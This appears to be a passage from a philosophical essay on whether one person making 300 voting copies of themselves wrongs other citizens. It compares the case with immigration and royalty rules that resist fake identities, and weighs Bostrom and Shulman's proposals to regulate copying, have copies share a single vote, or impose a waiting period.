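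They also worry that important values may not survive propaganda and rapid cultural change driven by AI, and think societies may have to protect the conditions for careful reflection. That could justify limits on mass persuasion, but it would be dangerous to let a government decide which opinions had spread too far. A limit on speaking time that applies to all opinions would be safer.

### Three hundred new voters

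Suppose 100 people vote in a town, and one of them makes 300 copies, who all register. Each original voter's share of the vote falls from 1% to 0.25%. No price has changed, so this cannot be a pecuniary externality. Compensation is also harder to defend here than for lost wages. The owners of the lawyers' offices could use their gains to repay the lawyers, but paying citizens to accept less say in government would be close to buying votes.

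Losing political influence can also make other losses harder to repair. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds become a huge majority, democratic principles would give them control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. A lawyer who expected the state to make up her lost wages would then depend on the votes of digital minds.

The fall in her share of the vote from 1% to 0.25% does not by itself show that anyone has wronged her. She has a claim to an equal vote, not to 1% of the total. If 300 immigrants became citizens, her share would fall by the same amount, but her vote would still count as much as anyone else's.

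The copies differ from the immigrants because one person decided to create them and could probably predict how they would vote. Together with the original, they have 301 of the 400 votes, so as long as they agree, the other 99 voters cannot change any result. Immigrants would be more likely to disagree among themselves. Parents who wanted extra votes would have to wait about 18 years, and their children might vote against them.

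Unlike royalties, votes are allotted per person. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) calls a payment rule Sybil-proof if artists cannot gain by splitting into several identities. Neither way of dividing royalties rewards splitting, because both count plays, not artists. Voting does reward it, since a lineage of 300 voters has 300 votes even if it persuades no one, while 300 musicians with no listeners earn nothing.

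This helps explain why a voter may have a claim when a competitor does not. A lineage wins three quarters of the legal market because clients who were free to stay with their old lawyers chose it instead. Nobody outside the lineage chose to give it three quarters of the votes. Its opponents must still obey the laws it makes, and unlike clients they cannot simply go elsewhere. Democracies ask people to obey laws they voted against partly because everyone had an equal say in making them. That reason is much weaker if one person can create a majority, even though officials count every ballot equally.

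On this view, someone who makes copies to win elections wrongs the other citizens, but the copies do not wrong anyone by voting, because they have to obey the laws too. One could object that some religious groups have large families and gain votes over the generations, and nobody thinks this wrongs their neighbours. Copying differs partly in speed and control, so the claim against a copier is weaker if the copies arrive slowly or think for themselves.

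Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. In their earlier paper, they suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. In the example, each of the other 99 voters would keep 1% of the vote, while the original and the 300 copies would each have about 0.003%. Sharing a vote would protect the other voters, but it would leave 301 people with almost no say in laws they have to obey. This would be especially hard to defend years later, when the copies might no longer agree.

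Bostrom and Shulman also think a state might limit the political power of copies made illegally in large numbers, to discourage others from doing the same. But those copies would then lose their equal vote because of how they were created. Regulating copying in advance would avoid this, since everyone who came into existence could have a full vote. A milder measure would be a waiting period, like the one for immigrants, which would stop people from creating voters just before an election and give the copies time to form their own opinions. However, a patient copier could still end up with a majority.

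Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds who want to protect the rights of existing humans. The humans might then be safe even though they could no longer win a vote. But their safety would depend on voters whom somebody had designed to agree, which was the main objection to the 300 copies.
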